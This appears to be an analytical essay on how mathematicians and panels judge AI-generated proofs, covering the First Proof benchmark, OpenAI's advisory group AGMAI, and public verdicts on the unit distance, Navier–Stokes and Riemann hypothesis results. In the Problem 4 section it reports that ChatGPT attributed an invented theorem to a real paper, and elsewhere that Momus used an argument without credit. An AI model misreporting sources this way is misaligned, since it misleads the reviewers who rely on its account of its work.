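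Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best verdict on Problems 8 and 10 was major revisions, and every system failed on Problem 4. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its score may understate what the system can do.

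### What the same grade can hide

The organisers asked the referees to give the greatest weight to correctness. They also asked them to assess whether the solution contained new ideas or relied on standard techniques, and to comment on the writing and citations. The referees included these assessments in their reports, but the grades hardly reflect them.

Problems 2 and 3 show how much a verdict can leave out. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on his theorem about paper Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by twisting a strip of paper and joining its ends. The theorem limits how short the strip can be for its width. Schwartz reworded the question so that a system could not simply quote the theorem, and wrote that a correct solution unlike the original would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by translating the published proof into the new setting, and all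 three solutions received a verdict of minor revisions.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 3 received the same grade for something quite different. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had asked about a weighted sum of coin tosses, where each coin lands heads with probability p. They wanted to know for which p the sum reaches its average value with probability at least p. Their own argument proves that it does so for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to a famous conjecture about sums of real numbers. ProofCouncil did not find this link, which the contributors had named as their main novelty. But it proved the same bound for some other values of p, including a family of fractions 2/k for which the result appears to be new, and found counterexamples for nearly every p above 1/3. The referees judged the mathematics correct and "genuinely novel".

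To reach that verdict, the referees also had to decide not only whether the work was correct but how much of an answer was enough, since neither the humans nor ProofCouncil had settled the question for every p. They rejected Momus's answer, which proved the inequality for fractions 1/k, using a known argument without crediting it, and added a false conjecture about the remaining values.

The top grade doesn't guarantee insight either. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6, about whole-number lattices built from trees, was essentially flawless, but one referee said it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", which is a serious loss on Thurston's view of mathematics.

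Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, which means finding a family of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems each found a different correct interpretation. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the AI answers and simpler than the human one, though also more contrived and less natural. A ranking of results would need comparisons like these, and the referees seem to have made them without much trouble. The table still lists all three solutions as minor revisions.

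The pre-registered statements come closer to a record of significance, although the organisers didn't ask for one. Milojević and Sudakov volunteered that they saw their observation "more as a nice note than as a fundamental breakthrough". Sam Payne and Jidong Wang rated Problem 8 as an interesting technical proposition. Because they wrote these sentences before the test, their judgement could not shift afterwards, as Epoch AI's did over the hypergraph problem. Asking every contributor for one sentence on how much the result matters would have added little work.

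The statements about difficulty, by contrast, were poor guides to what the systems could do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on Problem 6, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Payne and Wang expected an advanced graduate student in the area to be able to solve Problem 8, but no system passed. Ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but these cases give some reason to doubt that the human effort behind a problem is a good measure of what an AI solution is worth.

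### A new route and a dead end

Problem 5 drew the strongest praise. It concerns an equation that one can picture as a string with both ends fixed at height zero. The string smooths out as heat does, random noise shakes it at every point, and it receives an infinitely sharp push wherever it is at height zero. An "invariant measure" is a statistical equilibrium for the string, meaning that if the string's shape starts out with this distribution, it keeps that distribution. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked whether there can be more than one such equilibrium, and took four to five weeks to prove that there can't.

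In the pre-registered statement, Mattingly explained that the push is too irregular for the classical methods. One of them relies on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with a simpler one that lacks the push. The three instead used methods that require only that the starting shape's influence fade in the long run.

ProofCouncil returned to a classical route and made it work. It first controlled the push with a "stochastic sewing lemma", a tool for adding up many small random contributions, which the human proof also uses, but differently. A bound based on Girsanov's theorem was then enough. Unlike the human proof, the argument also shows that after any finite time, an event that has probability zero in the equilibrium of the push-free equation has probability zero for the string too. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and the organisers reported that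 the new approach had impressed them.

The panel rejected the other three systems' answers to Problem 5, and these answers show what specialist referees contribute. ChatGPT's purported complete proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lies in that exception. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. The UCLA harness proved a known result, then listed conditions that would imply uniqueness without showing that any of them held. Momus's answer, labeled a partial solution, contained nothing new.

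ProofCouncil's proof received the same grade as two solutions to Problem 7, which asked whether a certain geometric complex can always shrink to a point. The people who posed that problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of it, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Only the referees' reports show which of these solutions contained a new idea. But the reports on Problem 5 are about the proof, and nobody asked the referees how much it matters that the string has only one equilibrium.

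Every system did badly on Problem 4. Larry Guth had proved the result as a postdoc in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. The problem concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that send boundary to boundary, cover the target once overall and never increase the area of any surface. The systems had to show that if the first box is very thin compared with the second, either the product of its two longest sides or its total volume must be large enough to compensate.

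The four systems failed in very different ways:

- ProofCouncil made what the editors called non-trivial progress beyond the existing literature and stated openly that it had not finished. Its argument ended in a complicated inequality that it gave no reason to believe. One referee found some of Guth's ideas in it "but not the most novel idea".
- The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
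- ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which contains no such statement. All three referees noticed.
- Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted them by enlarging both boxes by a factor c: one side of each inequality grows like c⁴ and the other like c⁵, so neither can hold at every size.

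All four attempts received "reject". The organisers' summary, that no system made substantial progress, is slightly at odds with their own account of ProofCouncil's attempt. The shared grade is fair as a test of whether AI can solve the problem. It is much less fair as a measure of what the attempts are worth to a mathematician, who may be able to use a partial result that goes beyond the literature but not an invented theorem.

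### What the panel did not try to measure

Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers little of mathematics. They consider finding interesting conjectures, and the right definitions and frameworks for approaching them, at least as important as proving the conjectures. They restricted the test to proofs because they "do not have concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether AI can do this other work.

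That restriction settles most of the question of significance in advance. Each problem arose in somebody's research, and before any AI saw it, a mathematician had decided it was worth solving. In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz describes the problems of the first batch as lemmas, results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger proof. The second batch was similar, since most of its problems and solutions belong to forthcoming papers. A lemma usually gets its significance from the theorem it helps prove, and the AI systems had no part in choosing that theorem.

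First Proof's referees always had a human solution to compare with and an author who could explain why the question had come up. When an AI company runs its model on thousands of questions, the model or its operators choose what to prove. A panel reviewing an unsolicited theorem would have no such solution or author to consult, and would find it easier to check the proof than to judge the theorem's significance.

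### The third batch

First Proof repeated the exercise in the autumn with new problems and announced the results on 14 October (First Proof, 2026). Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade anonymous solutions from five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered directly, and the other four were harnesses: a new version of ProofCouncil; MerLean, from a second academic team; Siege, from Anthropic; and Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download.

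The organisers changed the scoring in two ways. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and wrong answers could score below zero, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores run from −1 to 1, and that a solution counts as correct at 0.5 or above. If a completely wrong answer scores −1 and a perfect one scores 1, submitting raises a system's score on average only when its chance of being right is better than even.

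ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege submitted only five solutions, three of which were correct. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

First Proof reports two more correct answers than in June for both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. The June verdicts give ProofCouncil only six passes, so the comparison apparently credits it with a seventh, Problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved without the server errors. The problems were new, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and the rule for passing had changed, so the two batches are not a controlled comparison. The improvement is still probably real, given its size.

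Separate scores fix one fault of the June grades, in which a correct proof could obscure bad writing. ProofCouncil produced nine correct solutions, but a third of its responses had a negative average score for exposition, and the reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ten. For GPT-6 Astra, they found adequate citations in only four.

However, none of the three scores measures novelty or significance. In June the organisers could reasonably focus mainly on correctness, since more than half of the solutions failed. With the best system at nine out of ten, correctness will soon do little to distinguish between strong systems, and a panel that wants to judge the value of their proofs will have to score something else.

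### An advisory group for results nobody has read

OpenAI then faced the question of significance on a larger scale. On 21 September 2026, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. The company had not released the proofs. The announcement also introduced AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

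OpenAI had first approached some of the nine about an external advisory board for the company. By AGMAI's account, those mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead, and invited the others. The members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Srivastava is also one of First Proof's organisers. Hairer had signed the Fields medallists' declaration and Gowers had declined to, so the members do not all agree on what mathematics is for.

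OpenAI said that the group would be "a bridge to the mathematical community". WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) lists the subjects on which the group would advise: how to review and share emerging results, academic and professional standards, and how OpenAI's tools can support research and learning. The list includes advice on how to review results, but it does not include having the nine members read proofs and report which of them matter. First Proof's referees, by comparison, read 39 solutions and reported which were right.

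According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, the group's members may offer OpenAI unrequested advice, comment on the company's effect on mathematics and publish their recommendations, but they will not advise on the pace of its internal progress. They are unpaid, and AGMAI offers the same non-binding advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

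AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations eight days after OpenAI's announcement, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI first asks AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. For labs that continue anyway, its recommendations depend on whether anybody understands the proof.

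If a mathematician fully understands the result and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply. That person posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks. If nobody understands the result, the lab has more to do:

- search the literature for related ideas, and have a model rewrite the proof as a readable paper;
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, preferably one that allows comments;
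- publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible;
- explain how the model came to work on that problem and, for a large release, how many comparable problems it failed to solve.

After that, the lab should help fund the work of understanding the result. The group insists that this work stay "organic and community led", without direction from the labs.

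Most of these steps help reviewers. A proof with honest references and a clear introduction is much easier to assess, and reviewers need the failures to judge the system as a whole. But the recommendations contain no test of significance. Under the first principle, labs should release "significant mathematical results" as soon as possible, so each lab must first decide which of its results are significant. The level of support should then depend on the "importance and complexity" of the output, so somebody has to judge importance before the money can be shared out. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures for distributing funds to choose which efforts receive support, rather than choosing itself or leaving the choice to the labs. This is a sensible safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it also means that the nine mathematicians best placed to assess OpenAI's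 results as a group have left that assessment to others.

OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once on 6 October. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics, an organisation of mathematicians critical of the AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position and rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics (AHM, 2026). The accusation is partly fair, because AGMAI did ask labs to stop. But AGMAI wrote most of its document for labs that would not stop, so OpenAI could follow much of the advice while disregarding the opening request. Nobody could have assessed 700 manuscripts in a day, so the association's judgement of the mathematics can't rest on a full review. The association objects to how OpenAI produces and publishes mathematics, and this objection would apply equally to a release full of excellent theorems.

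### Can nine people speak for mathematics?

One could object that nine eminent mathematicians cannot represent the field. All of them hold posts in the United States, Britain, France, Switzerland or Italy, mostly at very famous institutions, and at least three have won the Fields Medal. They may well judge the importance of results differently from someone who teaches at a small university and publishes in a narrow speciality.

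Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, concedes that AGMAI's nine members "clearly don't form a representative sample" of a community with a wide range of strongly held opinions, and expects that whatever they recommend will upset a sizeable part of it. But Hairer argues that refusing would have been worse. Mathematicians had complained about poor scholarship in AI companies' announcements, so they could hardly decline to answer when a company asked how to do better. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Hairer had signed the medallists' declaration, which nearly 8,000 people had endorsed by then and which called on the companies to help address these problems urgently, and thought it would be hypocritical to then turn down the first chance of a channel to them.

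These are good reasons for somebody to talk to OpenAI, but they don't show that these nine should do it. Jérôme Buzzi commented on Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them scholarly standards if they had cared, and that mathematicians might do better to organise among themselves. Hairer acknowledges that the labs can ignore the group, and he considers it naive to think they won't try to use its statements for publicity.

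The group used the survey to answer the charge that it was unrepresentative. Anyone could reply, which brought in opinions from far beyond its nine members, but people who fill in a form within a week of a controversy are not a random sample of mathematicians either. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, though a plurality can be less than half. The survey also asked how labs should release results. Finding out which results mathematicians consider significant would take a far larger and more careful survey, because very few of the respondents could judge any particular theorem on the list.

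## Verdicts given in public by leading mathematicians

Most AI-generated theorems are never reviewed by a panel like First Proof's, which needs organisers, referees and a meeting. Often the only public judgement of a theorem's significance is a remark by a well-known mathematician, in a post on X, a company's announcement or a short essay published alongside the proof. Few of these mathematicians intend their remarks as measurements, but companies and newspapers use them that way.

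The company behind a result often decides who comments first. In May 2026, after an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, two mathematicians at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. Timothy Gowers heard the news on a video call. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), an email about the result went out the next morning to Gowers and his eight future coauthors on that paper.

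Commentators also differ in how much they have read. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra, one of which extended a theorem about quantum games that Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that Yuen had received a draft a couple of days earlier but had been too busy to look at it, and that he commented because the news was already out. He presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation, and wrote that he did not understand it yet. Yuen was open about all of this, but someone who read only the "Wow" at the start of his post would miss these caveats.

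### Ten problems that someone had already solved

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on an Erdős problem and found a paper with the answer. He contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. Scientific American reports that they then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

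Sellke's post described the ten problems as "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers he did not know about, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On his site, "open" means that Bloom personally knows of no solution. The researchers deleted most of the original posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

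Public comment worked very well here. The dispute was about novelty, which anyone can settle by producing the earlier paper, and Bloom, who knew the most about the list, was reading X. No panel could have corrected the claim as quickly. Bloom did not have to say whether the ten solutions mattered, which would have been harder, but they were useful to his project. He had started the site hoping that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, and finding a solution in a forgotten paper serves that purpose as well as a new proof does.

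By the following May, Sawhney and Sellke were both at OpenAI, and they asked Litt to check the unit distance proof. This time the company had outside mathematicians read the proof before announcing anything.

### Nine mathematicians on one counterexample

The conjecture was that n points in the plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026 and published the companion paper with it. In that paper, the nine mathematicians gave a shorter version of the proof, and each wrote a personal commentary.

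Most verdicts were very favourable. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and noted that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to find one. Litt described it as the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself and not just as a sign of what was coming. Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, widely considered the field's top journal, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion.

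Gowers's commentary also contains the most detailed reasoning. He had misunderstood the video call and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture, which made him wonder whether mathematicians would soon be finished. Learning that it was a disproof came as a relief, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. To make this more precise, he used an idea from his research group, which measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient list of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

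2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists, so each additional bit doubles the search. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. That is nominally one bit, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The next step is to generalise Erdős's square grid, using larger number systems in place of the whole numbers. Will Sawin, another of the nine, suggested a further hint, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems instead of a fixed one. Gowers guesses that the complete list would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, though he calls this wild speculation. The guess explains how he could rate the result so highly and still be relieved, because it concerns how hard the proof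 was to find, not how much the theorem matters.

Others disagreed about how impressive the discovery was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same nine people a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading the AI's, though she adds that nobody had any reason to assemble them. Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, and he warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His failure is some evidence against Wood's estimate, but a short attempt by one person is much weaker than the group effort she describes.

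Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry and answered "a moderated yes", because it shows that number theory bears on such questions more than people suspected. In the next paragraph he wrote that some in the area might be disappointed, since the counterexample introduces none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. OpenAI (2026) quoted the first paragraph in its announcement but not the second.

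Press coverage also left out the context of Gowers's remark about the *Annals*. He had begun his commentary by saying that he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* said below its headline that this was the first AI proof likely to have made the top journal if humans alone had produced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that Gowers would have accepted the paper, without mentioning that he was describing a hypothetical quick opinion. Both versions make his conclusion sound like a referee's report, though neither is unfair to it.

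The favourable verdicts have held up so far. In the companion paper's version of the proof, the number of pairs grows like n to a power only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. OpenAI reported that a refinement by Sawin, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raises the excess to 0.014. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors had written *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), on another famous conjecture, that any finite set of numbers has close to the largest possible number of either different sums or different products. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from the unit distance result. Bloom had predicted that number theorists would soon look closely at other problems in discrete geometry, and they did, partly through his own work and Sawin's.

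Some of the best evidence that the unit distance problem mattered predates the proof. On 16 April 2026, Bloom published a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems" to counter the impression that all of Erdős's questions were trivial, and the unit distance problem was his only choice from discrete geometry. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

OpenAI's announcement of its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September raised a dispute over credit as well as the question of the result's importance. The proof concludes that the equations of fluid flow sometimes break down under extreme conditions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a rival proof with AI assistance. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims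 blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alpöge publicly disputed OpenAI's claim to the credit.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see it solved. But he named Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes. They had developed an unusual strategy that both AI-assisted teams relied on heavily. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Buckmaster was competing with OpenAI and had an interest in making its contribution look smaller, but his praise is easier to believe because it reduces his own share of the credit just as much.

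Experts also had to decide which problem OpenAI had solved. The proof uses "forcing", an outside force that acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording permits this, so the official problem is solved. But many experts think of the problem without the force, and it isn't clear whether the proof can be extended to that version. Scientific American expected some mathematicians to say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a loophole. On that view, the theorem is less significant than the prestige of a Millennium Prize Problem would suggest, even if the proof is correct.

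Two weeks later, mathematicians who had tried to read OpenAI's paper thought the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). His verdict was predictable, since he had signed the Fields medallists' declaration. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University reached nearly the same conclusion, which is more convincing coming from him because he uses AI in his own research. He thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

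### "An instant Fields Medal"

OpenAI's mass release of 6 October included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann zeta function takes complex inputs, and the location of its zeros determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on the line with real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrowed as the imaginary part grew. The new manuscript excludes all zeros with real part above 7/8, whatever their imaginary part. A companion manuscript uses a different method to prove the weaker bound 11/12.

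Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, wrote on X that if a human had done this, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces his post, which then suggests a second medal because the results also rule out "Siegel zeros", a related kind of exception that mathematicians had been unable to exclude.

Kontorovich's remark about the Fields Medal spread at once. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* printed it and also reported that nobody had independently verified the papers. Roberts opened *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* with it. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reported that leading mathematicians considered the result worthy of a Fields Medal, but it quoted only one, Kontorovich, mentioning the medal.

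Kontorovich could hardly have checked the proof in that time, but an expert could see within minutes that the theorem was extremely important if true, because number theorists had long known what would follow from a strip of fixed width without zeros. However, a Fields Medal normally honours the ideas in a person's work as well as its conclusions, and Kontorovich's post discusses only the theorem, not the ideas in the proof.

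Quanta reported on 19 October that the specialists who had read the proof broadly agreed the result was correct, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications astonishing and said that, in a sense, the great majority of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from this partial result. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech was more careful. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that on 22 October he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it, and he thought it too early to say whether it would help with the full hypothesis. Earlier techniques of Dunn's and Radziwiłł's contributed to the proof, so they are about the best-qualified readers available, but they also have some reason to be pleased with it.

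On 20 November, 45 days after the release, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, a possibility no one had raised in these verdicts. The quasi-Riemann theorem then lost much of its standing because it became an immediate corollary. If all the zeros lie on the line at 1/2, none lie beyond 7/8. Any lasting value of OpenAI's manuscripts must come from their methods.

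Alpöge's proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it is far too long for any human to check. Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, called it "an announcement of historic significance". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He also noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet, so their praise can only be for the theorem, whose importance was never in doubt.

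### Terence Tao's running commentary

Tao's commentary is more systematic than any of these reactions. Besides posting about individual results, he started a public page that tracks what AI tools have contributed to each Erdős problem. He had experience from the Polymath Project, in which anyone could help solve a problem online. According to Quanta Magazine, he saw early on that organising and checking the contributions might be the biggest challenge.

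Tao's main habit is to separate claims that an announcement would run together. In January 2026 he reported that AI had solved Erdős problem 728, and he called this a milestone. In the same sentence, Tao specified that:

- the AI had worked "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt;
- it had solved the problem in the spirit intended, which the website's community had to reconstruct;
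- nobody had found the result in the literature, as far as he knew;
- people had found similar results with similar proofs.

Each of these could have turned out differently and changed what the solution was worth. Tao pointed out that in most earlier cases, someone later found a solution in the literature.

He also saw that, in the first few months of results, the more the AI had done by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, while harder problems needed more human involvement. A count of solved problems doesn't show this difference. According to Scientific American, Tao's page credited AI tools with helping to move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column after October 2025, but most of the help was literature search. Tao warns on the page against treating such numbers as a score,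 since the problems differ enormously in difficulty.

The page also cautions that people report successes much more readily than failures. A list of successes is weak evidence of how good a system is unless readers know how many problems were attempted. Wood made the same complaint about the unit distance result. OpenAI had tested its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement does not give their number. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not give a number either. The October release did include one, about 4,000 problems. This is an improvement, and it came after months of public pressure from people like Tao and Wood.

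Tao's view of AI changed considerably in a year. In October 2025 he saw only "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions and thought the tools were most useful for saving time on tedious work. By January he was describing a genuine increase in capability. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that Tao and Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, both expected AI to have a significant impact, though Venkatesh was more cautious. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites Tao's blog post of 3 July, which digests the unit distance constructions. By September he was predicting the end of an "era of proof scarcity", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). He also posted the medallists' declaration that month.

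Even so, Tao underestimated the speed of progress. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that, not long before Alpöge's announcement, he had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Someone can be wrong by 24 years about what AI can do and still be a good judge of a finished theorem. But mathematicians often mix judgements about AI with judgements about theorems in one post, and their standing lends weight to both.

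The page is a good record of who did what and whether it was new, but it doesn't cover how much each solution matters. Tao sometimes judges that in his posts, though his judgments are one person's opinion.

### How much nine opinions are worth

Public comment has advantages over a panel's grades. The commentators can be the leading experts on a question, and they give reasons that anyone can dispute. People can also find errors quickly. After the ten Astra results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Anthropic's Fable and had solutions to half of them within a day, which suggested that Astra's lead over its rivals was smaller than it had seemed. Alpöge worked for one of those rivals and knew that the problems could be solved, but he described his set-up and promised to post the proofs so that others could judge the comparison.

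The mathematicians who comment publicly are not a representative sample, however. Kontorovich posted because the theorem amazed him. A number theorist who thought it merely good had little reason to post, and no newspaper would have led with that opinion. People with strong objections also speak up, so enthusiasm and hostility are probably both overrepresented in the published opinions. When a company solicits the comments, it can also choose whom to ask and what to quote.

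Several commentators may also be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. Suppose that n people estimate a result's significance, that their errors all have variance s², and that any two of the errors have correlation r. The average of their estimates has an error with variance

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m people with independent errors would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n opinions are worth:

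m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If nine commentators' errors correlate at 0.5, their opinions are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Averaging them cuts the typical error only to about three-quarters of one person's, whereas averaging nine independent opinions would cut it to a third.

| Correlation between errors | Nine opinions are worth | However many people comment, at most |
|---|---|---|
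| 0 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. It exists because averaging cancels each person's individual errors but not the error they share.

Nobody has measured r for mathematicians who judge AI-generated results, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The companion paper on the unit distance problem gives some reasons to think the correlation was substantial. All nine authors heard from the same company and studied the same proof. They also influenced one another. Gowers asked Sawin for one of his hints, and Alon and Bloom refer readers to their colleagues' remarks. Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of the problem before, and Litt knew little about its history, so they probably relied on others to judge its importance. Sawin and Victor Wang gave no overall verdict, but leaving them out barely changes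 the result, because seven opinions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.75 independent ones.

The same people also take part in several other procedures for judging AI mathematics. Bloom and Litt sit on the editorial board for Epoch AI's open problems, and Gowers and Wood belong to AGMAI. Because of this overlap, agreement between Epoch AI's board and the companion paper on a problem's importance is weaker confirmation than it looks.

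Nine people who are all correct also agree, so agreement alone does not prove that errors are correlated. The nine differed over how hard the counterexample was to find and how much it taught them, so they were not simply repeating each other. The formula also treats everyone as equally reliable, but Alon surely knows better than most of his co-authors what matters in discrete geometry.

Two people whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as 2/1.1, or about 1.8, independent opinions, the same as nine people whose errors correlate at 0.5. A journalist would therefore learn about as much from two experts who had not spoken to each other or to the company as from nine who had. An opinion given before the result, such as Bloom's list of ten problems, is better still.

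## How far experts agree, and whether their verdicts last

If two equally qualified mathematicians would grade the same theorem very differently, its grade depends mostly on which of them the organisers asked. Researchers check for this by having several judges rate the same works separately and comparing the ratings. They can't simply count how often the judges agree, because judges who graded at random would sometimes agree too.

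### Two measures of agreement

Suppose two mathematicians score six results for significance from 1 to 10, and each would publish any result they score 5 or above.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement on categories exceeds chance:

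κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of works on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. The two judges agree about publishing A and B and about rejecting E and F, so p_o is 4/6, or 2/3. Each would publish three of the six works, so p_e is 1/2, and kappa is (2/3 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2), or 1/3. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

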